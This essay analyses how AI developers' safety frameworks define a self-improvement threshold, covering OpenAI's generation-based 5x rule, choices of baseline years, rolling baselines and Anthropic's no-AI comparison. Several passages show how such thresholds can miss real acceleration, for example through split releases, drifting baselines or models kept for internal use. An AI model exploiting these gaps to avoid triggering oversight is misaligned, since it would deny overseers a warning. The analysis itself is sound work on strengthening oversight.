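AI companies plan and name their work in generations, so the people who must apply the threshold know the unit well. At OpenAI, these people are the internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership, which decides. Most of them will have used o1 and o3 daily and can say whether a new model feels like a comparable step.

The unit also covers improvement from any source. This matters for o1 and o3, because both are reasoning models that owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 suggests that a threshold based on pretraining loss would have missed most of the step in OpenAI's example.

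Models can saturate a benchmark, but a count of model generations has no ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. A threshold tied to either score could hardly register the next model's improvement. OpenAI also dropped two of its own self-improvement tests, one because models were saturating it and the other because some of the problems turned out to be impossible under test conditions.

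The calculation is also simple, since it divides one length of time by another and needs no logarithm or scaling law. Outsiders can look up release dates without access to a company's training records.

### Dating the step from o1 to o3

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025, the day after it published the threshold. The length of one generation depends on which of these four dates are used to measure it. The last column of the table shows the acceleration multiplier an evaluator would report for each length if a later generation took exactly four weeks.

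| Interval | Length | One fifth | Multiplier at 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview to o3 announcement | 99 days (14.1 weeks) | 2.8 weeks | 3.5x |
| o1 release to o3 release | 132 days (18.9 weeks) | 3.8 weeks | 4.7x |
| o1-preview to o3 release | 216 days (30.9 weeks) | 6.2 weeks | 7.7x |
| Implied by OpenAI's "4 weeks" | 140 days (20 weeks) | 4 weeks | 5x |

The interval from release to release comes closest to OpenAI's example and would round to four weeks. It also compares like with like, since it starts and ends with a finished product. But only 26 of its 132 days fall in 2024, the year the threshold names. (Whether 2024 is a good baseline year is a separate matter.)

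The interval from o1-preview to the announcement of o3 falls entirely within 2024. It consistently uses each model's first public appearance, but the two appearances were not equivalent. Customers could use o1-preview on the day it came out, while OpenAI only demonstrated o3, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the same model as the one it had demonstrated.

The longest interval mixes the two approaches by starting with an early version and ending with a finished one. The opposite mix, from the release of o1 to the announcement of o3, is 15 days. OpenAI can't have meant one fifth of that, which is three days.

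These differences could decide whether a company passes a 5x threshold. A company that produced a generation every five weeks would pass with a baseline of 216 days, but would reach only 3.8x with a baseline of 132 days and 2.8x with one of 99. All three baselines give more than 5x if a generation takes less than about 20 days, and none does if it takes more than about 43. Between those values, the result depends on which dates the evaluator picked for the baseline.

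OpenAI may have had something else in mind, such as the time from the start of work on one model to the start of work on the next. Nobody outside the company can date that. Development times would also answer a different question. Suppose that two teams each need 40 weeks to build a model and finish 20 weeks apart. If the company adds three more teams and staggers all five evenly, a new model appears every eight weeks, though each still takes 40 weeks to build. Provided that every model is a full step above the last, progress has become 2.5 times as fast, and only the interval between models shows it. (Hiring caused this speedup, so it would not count towards a threshold about AI.)

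### Counting the releases of 2026

OpenAI released models much more often in the autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative, and GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the family, followed on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes a 7 October update to both. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November.

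The table compares OpenAI's implied 20 weeks with three ways of counting generations. The last row uses GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025.

| What counts as a generation | Time per generation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Every one of the five release dates | 19 days on average | 7.5x |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 days | 1.9x |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 392 days | 0.4x |

The highest multiplier is about twenty times the lowest, a much wider spread than the one caused by uncertainty about the dates of o1 and o3. Counting every release is clearly wrong, since Sol and Luna were not meant to surpass Astra. The middle row is the most sensible of the three. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as OpenAI's frontier model and Sol as its efficient model for everyday work, so a step between flagships should run from Astra to Astra. It is still unclear whether a change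 from 6 to 6.2 is a whole generation.

Model names don't help in counting generations. OpenAI skipped the name o2 to avoid a clash with the telecoms brand O2, so the move from o1 to o3 looks like two steps but was one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* places GPT-5.2 within the GPT-5 series, which suggests that only a change in the first number makes a new generation. OpenAI also advertised GPT-6 Astra as "a new generation of intelligence". On that reading, OpenAI's generations came more slowly after 2024. The update of 7 October didn't bring a new version number.

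The steps between generations also differ in size. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2. Both models have the same version number and came out on the same day. GPT-6.2 Sol also roughly matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. That may be the bigger advance for customers, but there is no obvious way to include it in a count of generations, because it did not make OpenAI's best model better.

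Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different scale. Epoch measured progress of 14 points a year for reasoning models, so the 4-point gain equals about 15 weeks of progress at that rate. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, which matters more for automating AI research, it scored 164, three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

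A company that splits each improvement into two releases doubles its count of generations without making more progress. It may do so without intending to mislead anyone. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same day as the threshold, noted that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. Releases were therefore likely to become smaller and more frequent even if AI did none of the research.

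Delays distort the count in the opposite direction. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and it put its largest planned run on hold. A two-week pause matters little when a generation takes 20 weeks, but it stretches a four-week generation to six weeks and lowers the multiplier from 5 to 3.3. A company could fall below the threshold because it was careful, even though its models could speed up research as much as before. It could also stay below the threshold by keeping a finished model for internal use, where the model might accelerate research the most.

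### The objection that generations cannot be compared

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objected in May 2026 that OpenAI gives no working definition of a generational improvement and no way to tell when progress across different releases is equivalent. Later releases support this objection, since one autumn can yield 0.4x or 7.5x. The critique calls the threshold "hardly falsifiable" because no set of releases would force OpenAI to agree that it had crossed the line. It adds that OpenAI certifies itself. Outside organisations helped test GPT-5.5 for every category of danger that the framework tracks except self-improvement.

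The best defense of measuring progress in model generations is that every more precise measure has also had problems. Slope ratios depend on where the evaluator places the break in the trend line, pretraining loss and benchmark indices have given conflicting results on whether progress sped up, and task horizons are least reliable for the newest models. An exact rule based on any of these could force a halt over a measurement artifact or miss a real acceleration. The company would then have to either follow a rule it knew was wrong or break its promise. A loose unit lets people who know the models weigh all the evidence. OpenAI describes the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

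A fivefold speedup is also large enough that some of the vagueness may not matter. If OpenAI made an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 every two weeks, its progress would be more than five times as fast as any of the three baselines from 2024, and few people inside the company would dispute the speedup.

This is a good argument against tying the threshold to one benchmark, but a weaker defence of the present wording, because people need a standard to judge against. OpenAI could specify which two dates mark the 2024 step and how large that step was, and still leave the final decision to people. Those people currently work for the company that would have to stop development, and outsiders have no stated standard for checking their decision. The wording is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rules, which let it add a danger to the tracked categories only if it can build or adopt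 evaluations that measure that danger closely.

### Giving a generation a fixed size

The simplest solution is to define a generation as a fixed gain on a capability index. OpenAI could use the measured difference between o1 and o3. A rough substitute is Epoch's 14 points a year, which comes to about 5.4 points in 20 weeks. The threshold would then be a gain of 5.4 points every four weeks, or 70 points a year, regardless of how many models the company released or what it called them.

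A single four-week step would be too short to measure. If each score has a margin of error of about 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a margin of about 2.8 points. A true gain of 5.4 points could therefore be measured as anything from 2.6 to 8.2, or a pace of 2.4x to 7.6x. Over three steps (12 weeks), the range narrows to 4.1x–5.9x. OpenAI's condition that the pace must last several months would also make it easier to measure.

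A generation could also be defined as one doubling of the task horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days for the models of 2024, almost exactly OpenAI's implied 20 weeks per generation. The threshold would then be a horizon that doubles about every four weeks. This definition is easy to explain, but the match depends on the estimate. With Greenblatt's doubling time of 185 days for 2024, 20 weeks contain only three quarters of a doubling.

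Pretraining loss would be a less suitable metric, although OpenAI favours it as a common measure. Loss hardly changed in the period that includes o1 and o3, so a generation defined by loss would be tiny. At the pace METR measured after February 2026, OpenAI would complete a generation in less than three weeks and would already exceed 5x on speed alone.

Defining a generation as a fixed amount of progress loses part of the measure's appeal, because it means relying on benchmarks again, with their gaps and ceilings. An index handles ceilings better than a single test does, and OpenAI may already have a suitable one, since Mowshowitz lists an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" among the contents of the GPT-6.2 card. The company could date each gain from the day its best internal model first achieved it, so that delaying a release wouldn't affect the measurement, and record any days when it deliberately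 paused training. An outside evaluator could check the scores and dates. Crossing the threshold might require OpenAI to hold a formal review and publish its reasons, which would preserve the room for judgement that the current wording allows.

By this standard, the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was about three quarters of a generation, give or take half a generation. Sustaining a fivefold pace from there would have required the score of OpenAI's best model to rise from 166 points on 3 September to about 180 by 17 November, when GPT-6.2 came out.

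## Choosing the baseline years

To judge whether progress has sped up, an evaluator needs an earlier period of normal progress to compare against. OpenAI uses 2024, Google once used 2020–2024, and Anthropic used 2018–2024 until April 2026. Progress on Epoch's capability index was more than twice as fast after reasoning models arrived in September 2024 as before, so "twice the baseline" is a different speed for each choice of years.

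### The years each company chose

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, set a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Under its "working operationalization", the company would consider the threshold crossed once a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Anthropic's 2025 baseline covered the same years but was defined more exactly. It was the average yearly rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024, about 35x a year in effective compute. The February 2026 wording has no rate and no metric beyond "AI progress". It also leaves unclear whether all of 2024 counts, and whether the two years are average years or any two in the period. Anthropic replaced the calendar years 37 days later, in version 3.1, with a comparison to progress without significant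 AI help.

Google has named its baseline years in only one version of its framework. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions:

| Version | Date | Example of the speedup | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | 3x, for algorithmic progress | None stated |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 2x, for AI progress | 2020–2024 |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | None | "Historical rates" |
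| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | None | "Historical rates" |

The 3x threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) may describe the same acceleration as the later 2x threshold, even though it looks stricter. In Anthropic's worked example, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the pace of overall progress.

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0, it said it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the critical threats. The threshold did become narrower in one way, because the February 2025 version included any model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress, while the September version kept only "has been used". But Google also removed the multiplier and the years, which made the threshold harder to check. In version 3.1, Google says it may judge this threshold using information about its own progress, because it does not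 expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research. Outsiders cannot see that information or the rate Google compares it with.

Other companies are no more specific. METR's comparison of safety policies quotes the AI research thresholds of six developers. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, refers to a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", and Microsoft refers to AI "majorly accelerating AI R&D". Neither quoted definition includes a baseline year.

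OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline year for both of its self-improvement levels, so the baseline includes whatever help its staff were already getting from AI that year. For biological threats, the company instead compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in common use.

### What the periods contain

Training budgets grew rapidly from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic's estimate used a growth rate of 4.2x a year for training compute, or about 5,500x over six years. Chips improved much more slowly, so developers achieved most of this growth by buying more chips and running them for longer.

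AI coding help became available partway through the baseline years. GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic's baseline therefore includes several years with almost no such help, Google's includes about a year and a half, and OpenAI's includes no years without it. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because AI slowed developers down in METR's early-2025 trial. Those developers were not training frontier models, but the result makes it unlikely that AI had greatly accelerated research a year earlier.

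Reasoning models make a larger difference. Anthropic's 2025 baseline ended before o1-preview came out. The 111 days from its release to the end of 2024 make up 6% of Google's five-year baseline and 30% of OpenAI's one-year baseline. OpenAI's baseline therefore includes the end of the old pace, the jump that followed, and the start of a new pace.

### How the years move the bar

The table gives a rough comparison of the baselines based on Epoch's trend lines (6 points a year before reasoning models, a jump of 4.7 points, then 14 points a year). It assumes that the 6-point pace also held in the years before Epoch's data begins. The last column compares the 14-point pace with each baseline.

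| Baseline | Average rate (points a year) | Rate needed for 2x | Multiplier at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 to early 2024 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| 2018 to the end of 2024 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| 2020 to the end of 2024 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 1.9 |
| 2024 only | 13.1 | 26.3 | 1.1 |

A pace of 14 points a year is more than double one baseline and barely above another. Anthropic's February wording leaves unclear when its baseline period ends. If the period ends early in 2024, that pace comfortably exceeds the 2x threshold, but if it includes all of 2024, the pace only just reaches it. OpenAI combines the fastest of these baselines with the highest multiplier, so its 5x threshold would require about 66 points a year on this index.

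Whether a recent baseline sets a higher bar depends on the metric. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved in 2024, so on that metric 2024 would be easier to beat than the 2018–2024 average.

Effective compute also makes 2018–2024 a demanding baseline, because it counts the rapid growth in budgets as normal progress. If shortages of money, chips or electricity slowed the growth of training compute from 4.2x to 2x a year, algorithms and post-training would have to improve about 3.0 times as fast as usual to reach Anthropic's old 2x threshold, compared with 2.7 times if compute stayed on trend. AI could therefore be speeding up research a great deal while total progress stayed below the threshold.

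### The case for fixed years and for recent ones

The main advantage of a fixed baseline is that it cannot drift. If a company commits to 2020–2024, a doubling means the same pace in 2026 as in 2029, and people who disagree about whether it has happened are using the same comparison. If the metric is public, as Epoch's index and METR's task horizons are, outsiders can also check the baseline before anyone knows whether the company will want to find a doubling.

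A longer period also gives a steadier estimate. The difference between two index scores has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. Over five years, that is less than 0.6 points a year, so Google's 2x bar would lie between 13.7 and 16.0 points a year. With a one-year baseline, the margin is the full 2.8 points, so OpenAI's 5x bar could be anywhere from 52 to 80 points a year. The result would also change if a developer released a strong model in early January instead of late December.

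Recent years have better data, though. Two of the three growth rates behind Anthropic's 35x were very uncertain. Older models are also hard to place on a scale built for newer ones. The two-second task horizon of GPT-2 (2019) depends on a few very short tasks that are weak evidence of research ability, so small margins of error on 2019 scores may understate the uncertainty.

Recent years also reflect how companies are making progress now. From 2018 to early 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training larger ones on more text. Since then, they have relied much more on reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tool use. To measure what AI adds to today's research, an evaluator would ideally compare that research with the same kind of research done without AI.

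AI's contribution to research grows over time, so it has helped most in the most recent years. If the baseline already includes AI help, the measured speedup leaves out the acceleration from that help. For example, if AI had already made research progress 1.5 times as fast in the baseline year, a measured doubling would be a threefold acceleration compared with unaided research. This problem is minor for a 2024 baseline but would be serious for a 2026 one.

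### Why a rolling baseline can miss an acceleration

A rolling baseline, such as the average of the past year, keeps the data recent. It also accounts for improvements in oversight. A company whose safety staff and tools have adapted to last year's pace may mainly need to know whether progress has suddenly exceeded it.

The trouble starts when progress speeds up gradually. Suppose that the rate of progress grows exponentially, so that at time *t* it is:

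rate = *r* × e^(*at*)

Here *r* is the rate at the start and *a* is how quickly the rate itself grows. A rolling baseline is the average rate over the last *w* years. Integrating the rate over those years and dividing by *w* gives:

baseline = *r* × e^(*at*) × (1 − e^(−*aw*)) ÷ (*aw*)

When the evaluator divides the current rate by this baseline, the factor *r* × e^(*at*) cancels:

multiplier = *aw* ÷ (1 − e^(−*aw*))

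The baseline rises as quickly as the rate of progress, so time no longer appears in the formula and the multiplier stays the same however fast progress becomes.

If a rate grows 41% a year, *a* is about 0.35, and with a one-year baseline the formula gives 0.35 ÷ (1 − e^(−0.35)), or about 1.18. The table shows this example with a starting pace of 14 index points a year, assuming the growth began at least a year earlier.

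| Years elapsed | Points a year | Multiplier, fixed baseline | Multiplier, one-year rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 1.0 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 28 | 2.0 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 56 | 4.0 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 79 | 5.7 | 1.18 |

With a fixed baseline, the company crosses a 2x threshold after two years and a 5x threshold before the end of the fifth. With the rolling baseline, it never crosses either threshold. The rate would have to grow about fivefold every year to show 2x on a one-year rolling baseline, and more than 140-fold every year to show 5x.

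A longer window makes the test more sensitive:

| Length of rolling baseline | Multiplier if the rate grows 41% a year | Yearly growth in the rate needed to show 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.18 | 4.9x |
| 2 years | 1.39 | 2.2x |
| 3 years | 1.61 | 1.7x |
| 5 years | 2.11 | 1.4x |

But a longer window doesn't remove the problem. Under steady growth, a company with a three-year window would never reach the threshold. One with a five-year window would cross it once the growth had lasted long enough, then stay above it at a constant 2.11x. In both cases the multiplier depends only on how quickly the rate grows. It would be the same whether AI was improving at 20 points a year or 200, although the speed itself is what leaves safety teams short of time.

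Comparing each calendar year with the one before it has the same flaw in a milder form. If the rate of progress grows 41% a year, each year's progress is always 1.41 times the previous year's. The company would reach 2x only if the rate doubled every year.

Rolling baselines do better with sudden changes, but only briefly. If progress doubles in speed overnight, the multiplier over a one-year rolling baseline is 2x on the first day. Three months later, the past year includes nine months at the old pace and three at the new one, so the baseline has risen to 1.25 times the old pace and the multiplier has fallen to 1.6x. After a year it is back to 1x. An evaluator usually needs several months of data to confirm a speedup, and by then the multiplier has already dropped substantially. Even a fivefold speedup would measure only 2.5x after three months, so a company that combined a one-year rolling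 baseline with OpenAI's requirement that the pace last "several months" could hardly ever cross a 5x threshold.

None of the three companies has explicitly adopted a rolling baseline, but two of their practices could lead to one. Google's "historical rates" could mean 2020–2024 in one assessment and the previous year in the next. By the rough figures above, 14 points a year is nearly double the 2020–2024 pace but the same as the 2025 pace.

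A company can also roll its baseline forward by rewriting its policy. When OpenAI wrote its threshold in April 2025, 2024 was the latest complete year. If OpenAI moves the baseline to 2025 in its next version and to 2026 in the following one, each version will have a fixed baseline, but the threshold will still rise with the pace of progress. Each update may have a good reason, such as better data, which makes the drift harder to notice.

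### Why an old baseline can raise a false alarm

Keeping an old baseline creates the opposite risk. Progress may exceed twice the baseline rate because researchers found a better method or companies spent more, even if AI helped little.

For example, a company that measured only speed, and used the pace before reasoning models as its baseline, would have found a doubling within months of their arrival. The pace more than doubled because people had found a new way to train models, and AI was probably giving researchers little help at the time.

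A false alarm of this kind may lead the company to impose its strictest safeguards at the wrong time, which makes staff less willing to trust the threshold later. The company also loses the warning it wanted. If AI later doubles the reasoning-era pace from 14 to 28 points a year, the multiplier against the old baseline rises from 2.3 to 4.7, but this triggers no new warning because the company has already passed 2x and has no other threshold.

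The policies' causal conditions offer some protection against counting speedups that AI didn't cause. Under Anthropic's February wording, the model itself had to be able to compress the two years into one, so a speedup from human ideas would not have counted. But the evaluator then has to separate AI's contribution from everything else that has changed since the baseline, and more has changed since an older baseline. Suppose that reasoning methods raised the pace from 6 points a year to 14, and AI help then raised it by another 30%, to about 18. The multiplier measured against the baseline of 6 is 3.0, but AI accounts for only a factor of 1.3. The evaluator would have measured 1.3 directly against a baseline of 14.

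Compute budgets cause a similar problem. A company that trains its models with far more compute each year than it did in the baseline period may double its pace on a capability index without any change in how its researchers work. Anthropic's old baseline was less exposed to this because it included rapid growth in compute. But the same growth in compute might have produced fewer index points in 2019 than it does today.

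### Writing a baseline that avoids both traps

A usable baseline needs specific dates, named data and a numerical rate. The dates stop the baseline from shifting, the data let others repeat the measurement, and the rate keeps people from reopening disputes about past progress whenever the company approaches the threshold. OpenAI names a year but does not define the unit of progress. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to meeting these requirements because it gave dates and a rate, although outsiders could not check all of it.

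The dates also have to suit what the threshold is meant to detect. For a threshold on AI's contribution to research, the best period would begin after the last major change in how companies make progress and end before AI was helping much. The eleven months from the release of o1-preview to that of GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, fit fairly well. Reasoning models were available throughout, and the large increases in Anthropic's code output came later. Epoch's trend for reasoning models began at 137.3 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150, a gain of 12.7 points, or about 14 points a year. A company could therefore write:

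The baseline rate is 14 points a year. This is how fast the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose between 12 September 2024 and 7 August 2025, according to the copy of Epoch's data published with this policy. The threshold is 28 points a year.

This period is short, so the estimate is uncertain by about 3 points a year in either direction. The company accepts that error openly by choosing a number in advance. If it would rather have a false alarm than miss a real acceleration, it could instead choose the lower end of the range, 11 points a year, and set the threshold at 22.

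The rule also has to cover changes to the metric, because mixing results from two versions can create a false acceleration, as with METR's revised tasks. If Epoch rebuilds its index, the company should recalculate the baseline on the new version, using the same dates, and publish both baselines.

The company will sometimes have good reason to change the baseline years as well. To keep these changes from becoming a rolling baseline, it could report its multiplier against both the old years and the new ones, and keep the old threshold in force until outside reviewers accept the change. Readers could then see how much of any drop in the multiplier came from slower progress and how much from the new baseline.

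However carefully the company chooses its baseline, researchers could still make another breakthrough like reasoning models. If they made one next year without AI's help, progress could pass 28 points a year, and the company would still have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

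## Comparing with a world without AI help

A no-AI baseline is the pace research would have today without significant help from AI. Companies can only estimate this pace, whereas they can measure a past rate of progress. The estimate is worth attempting because much besides AI has changed since any past period.

The two baselines give different answers whenever something other than AI changes the pace. For example, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole, because other organisations still use much of the world's AI compute. Within a few years the leading companies may use a much larger share. Their growth would then depend more on how fast the world produces chips, and could slow. If AI help exactly offset that slowdown, a comparison with the past would give 1x, even though research would slow sharply without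 AI. Conversely, extra spending alone may double the pace, and a comparison with the past would then give 2x even though AI had contributed nothing.

### Anthropic's two revisions

In February 2026, Anthropic compared progress with that of 2018–2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, instead compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It also requires that AI plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, such that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

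Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the no-AI comparison and adds a second one. Progress must also be twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. The company also replaced "could lead to" with "seems likely to lead to". Both changes make the threshold harder to cross, since any progress that meets the July test would also have met the April one. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the July test.

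Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog why it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI progress were constant or slowing, even if progress were still dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. If other factors keep slowing research by as much as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong argument that the pace will stay the same. The company wants the threshold to mark the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which then speeds up the research further. It concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

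The three-generation rule prevents a single strong release from setting the threshold. On Epoch's public index, Claude Opus 4.6 briefly set a pace of 25 points a year, but the average falls to about 15 once the next release is included. Doubling the faster pace would give a threshold of 50 points a year instead of 30. Anthropic doesn't define a model generation, so the rule has some of the same vagueness as OpenAI's.

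An evaluator also has to decide when AI contributions became significant. If significant AI help began in late 2025, the fastest extended rate on Epoch's index without that help is about 14 points a year, and the threshold is 28. If it began in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models, the rate is about 6 and the threshold is 12.

### Three cases under three versions

Suppose a company's best models gained 10 index points a year from 2018 until AI began to contribute, and never improved faster for long. The table shows three ways things might have gone since then.

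| Case | Points a year now | Points a year without AI | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, but dependent on AI | 10 | 4 | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Faster through compute alone | 20 | 20 | Not crossed, if the evaluator checks the cause | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Faster through AI | 22 | 10 | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

The steady company progresses as fast as it did in 2018–2024, so it doesn't meet the February test. It meets version 3.1 because it is moving 2.5 times as fast as it would in a world without AI (10 ÷ 4). It doesn't meet version 3.4, because its pace only equals the fastest earlier rate. Its progress could also accelerate further if the slowdown elsewhere ended.

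The company that bought more compute makes two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The February wording was about "what a model could compress", but here the speedup came from the extra compute. Anthropic gave no separate test of the cause, so an evaluator who looked only at speed would have wrongly concluded that the company had crossed the threshold. Both later versions prevent this mistake by comparing the company's progress with what it would have been without AI, which gives 1x. Under version 3.4, once the company has kept up its pace of 20 points a year for three model generations, that pace becomes the fastest extended rate without AI, and the company would then need 40 points a year to cross the threshold.

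The company that sped up through AI reaches 2.2x on every comparison. It crosses the threshold in version 3.4 if the trend also seems likely to bring further acceleration, for instance because each new model helps researchers more than the last.

A mixture of causes is harder to judge. Suppose extra compute raises the pace from 10 to 15 points a year, and AI raises it from 15 to 24. Progress is then 2.4 times as fast as before, but only 1.6 times as fast as it would be with the same compute and no AI. Whether this counts as a doubling depends on whether the imagined company without AI has today's budget or the budget its old growth trend would have produced. Anthropic doesn't specify which. If the imagined company has today's compute and staff, the comparison already isolates AI's effect, and the separate condition about causes adds little. Anthropic included that condition, so it may have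 had the old trend in mind.

### Whether steady progress should count

Anthropic's revision makes sense if the danger is speed. A safety team that could keep up with 10 points a year has just as much time to prepare when AI supplies most of those points. The April test would also have become easier to meet every year because companies were getting used to AI. After several years, staff might be skilled mainly at directing AI agents, and much of the code might never have been read by a person. Research without AI might then run at a tenth of its actual pace, and the multiplier would be 10 even if progress had never sped up. Outsiders could also check the added comparison, since a company can publish an observed rate with the data behind it.

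The objection is that a masked acceleration is still dangerous, because whatever is masking it may end. In the steady case, AI makes research 2.5 times as fast, but a shortage of chips or ideas has cut the unaided pace from 10 to 4 points a year. If the shortage ends and the unaided pace recovers, the same AI help would produce 25 points a year. A year of progress at the old pace would then take less than five months. The company might have to prepare in only the time it takes to bring new data centres into use. With the April test, it would have had a warning while progress was still slow.

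Version 3.4 partly addresses this, because an expected doubling also counts. A company that knows its new data centres will open in six months should include them in its forecast. But it may not foresee a research breakthrough that removes a shortage of ideas, and the changelog's reasoning depends on the slowdown continuing.

Other parts of the policy cover some of the danger that exists even when the pace of progress is steady. Anthropic's automation threshold applies regardless of how fast progress is. Another threshold covers AI systems that the company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Neither would measure how much faster progress would become if compute stopped being scarce.

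Keeping both tests would be better than choosing between them. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. It could use the April test as the earlier threshold and reserve the full safeguards for the July test. The steady company would then have to report how much it depended on AI and plan for the end of the slowdown, without anyone declaring that runaway improvement had begun.

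### Subtracting compute and headcount

Estimating the no-AI rate starts with removing the growth that money and people can explain. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms normally each contribute 3x growth in effective compute per year. If effective compute grew 81x this year, twice the normal pace, and training compute grew 5x, then algorithms contributed the remaining 81 ÷ 5 = 16.2x. That is about 2.54 times their normal pace, since log(16.2) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.54.

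Some of that algorithmic speedup has ordinary causes too. Say the company has 1.3 times as many researchers as its old growth trend would have given it, and twice as much compute for experiments. Using the exponents preferred by Redwood Research, these extra resources would speed up algorithmic progress by:

1.3^0.55 × 2^0.45 ≈ 1.58

Dividing 2.54 by 1.58 leaves about 1.6x for AI. Without AI, algorithms would have improved 3^1.58, or about 5.7x, and effective compute would have grown 5 × 5.7, or about 28x. The acceleration multiplier against the no-AI baseline is log(81) ÷ log(28), or about 1.3. A company that had doubled its pace compared with the past would be well short of 2x compared with a world with the same staff and chips but no AI. Giving labour an exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 instead changes the result only to about 1.2 or 1.4.

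This method's weakness is that it credits AI with everything the evaluator failed to subtract, such as better data, good luck or a human idea as important as reasoning models. The algorithmic gain is also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that existing estimates of software progress could change by close to a factor of ten if some of their assumptions were relaxed. Methods that work better at larger scale add to the error, because AI may get credit for gains that came from larger training runs.

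How much of the compute to subtract is also debatable, because AI can be the reason a company bought it, as Tadepalli argues. Suppose again that a 3x uplift leads a company to triple its experiment compute, so that algorithms improve three times as fast. With Redwood's exponents, removing the AI but keeping the chips would still leave progress at 1.64x the original rate, so AI's direct contribution is 3/1.64, or 1.83x. Removing both would return progress to the original rate, so AI would get credit for the full 3x.

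Revenue from AI products also pays for chips. According to Todd, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8x in 2026. Anthropic's baseline leaves out only AI's contributions to research, and the policy lists compute among the other causes of a speedup. Read literally, the baseline describes a strange company that sells AI coding agents and spends the income on chips, but doesn't let its own researchers use the agents.

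### Surveys, usage logs and trials

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produce with AI than without it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a median estimate of about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI models. This is the right comparison for a no-AI baseline, but respondents had to imagine a way of working that they may have given up long ago.

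Usage logs are less subjective, but they record how much work AI did and give little evidence of how much that work mattered. In July, METR (2026) considered the possibility that AI speeds people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that is only 5–20% as valuable as ordinary code. If someone writes twenty times as much code and each line is worth a tenth as much, the total value only doubles. Anthropic says its eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

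A trial that randomly assigns who may use AI gives the best evidence of cause and effect. In a May comparison of types of evidence, METR (2026) described such trials as carefully controlled and perhaps a good guide to real work. Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat but hard to translate into an effect on research. Trials need people who will work without AI, and METR's follow-up trial showed that they are hard to find. According to the post quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR thought that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour had also affected who took part.

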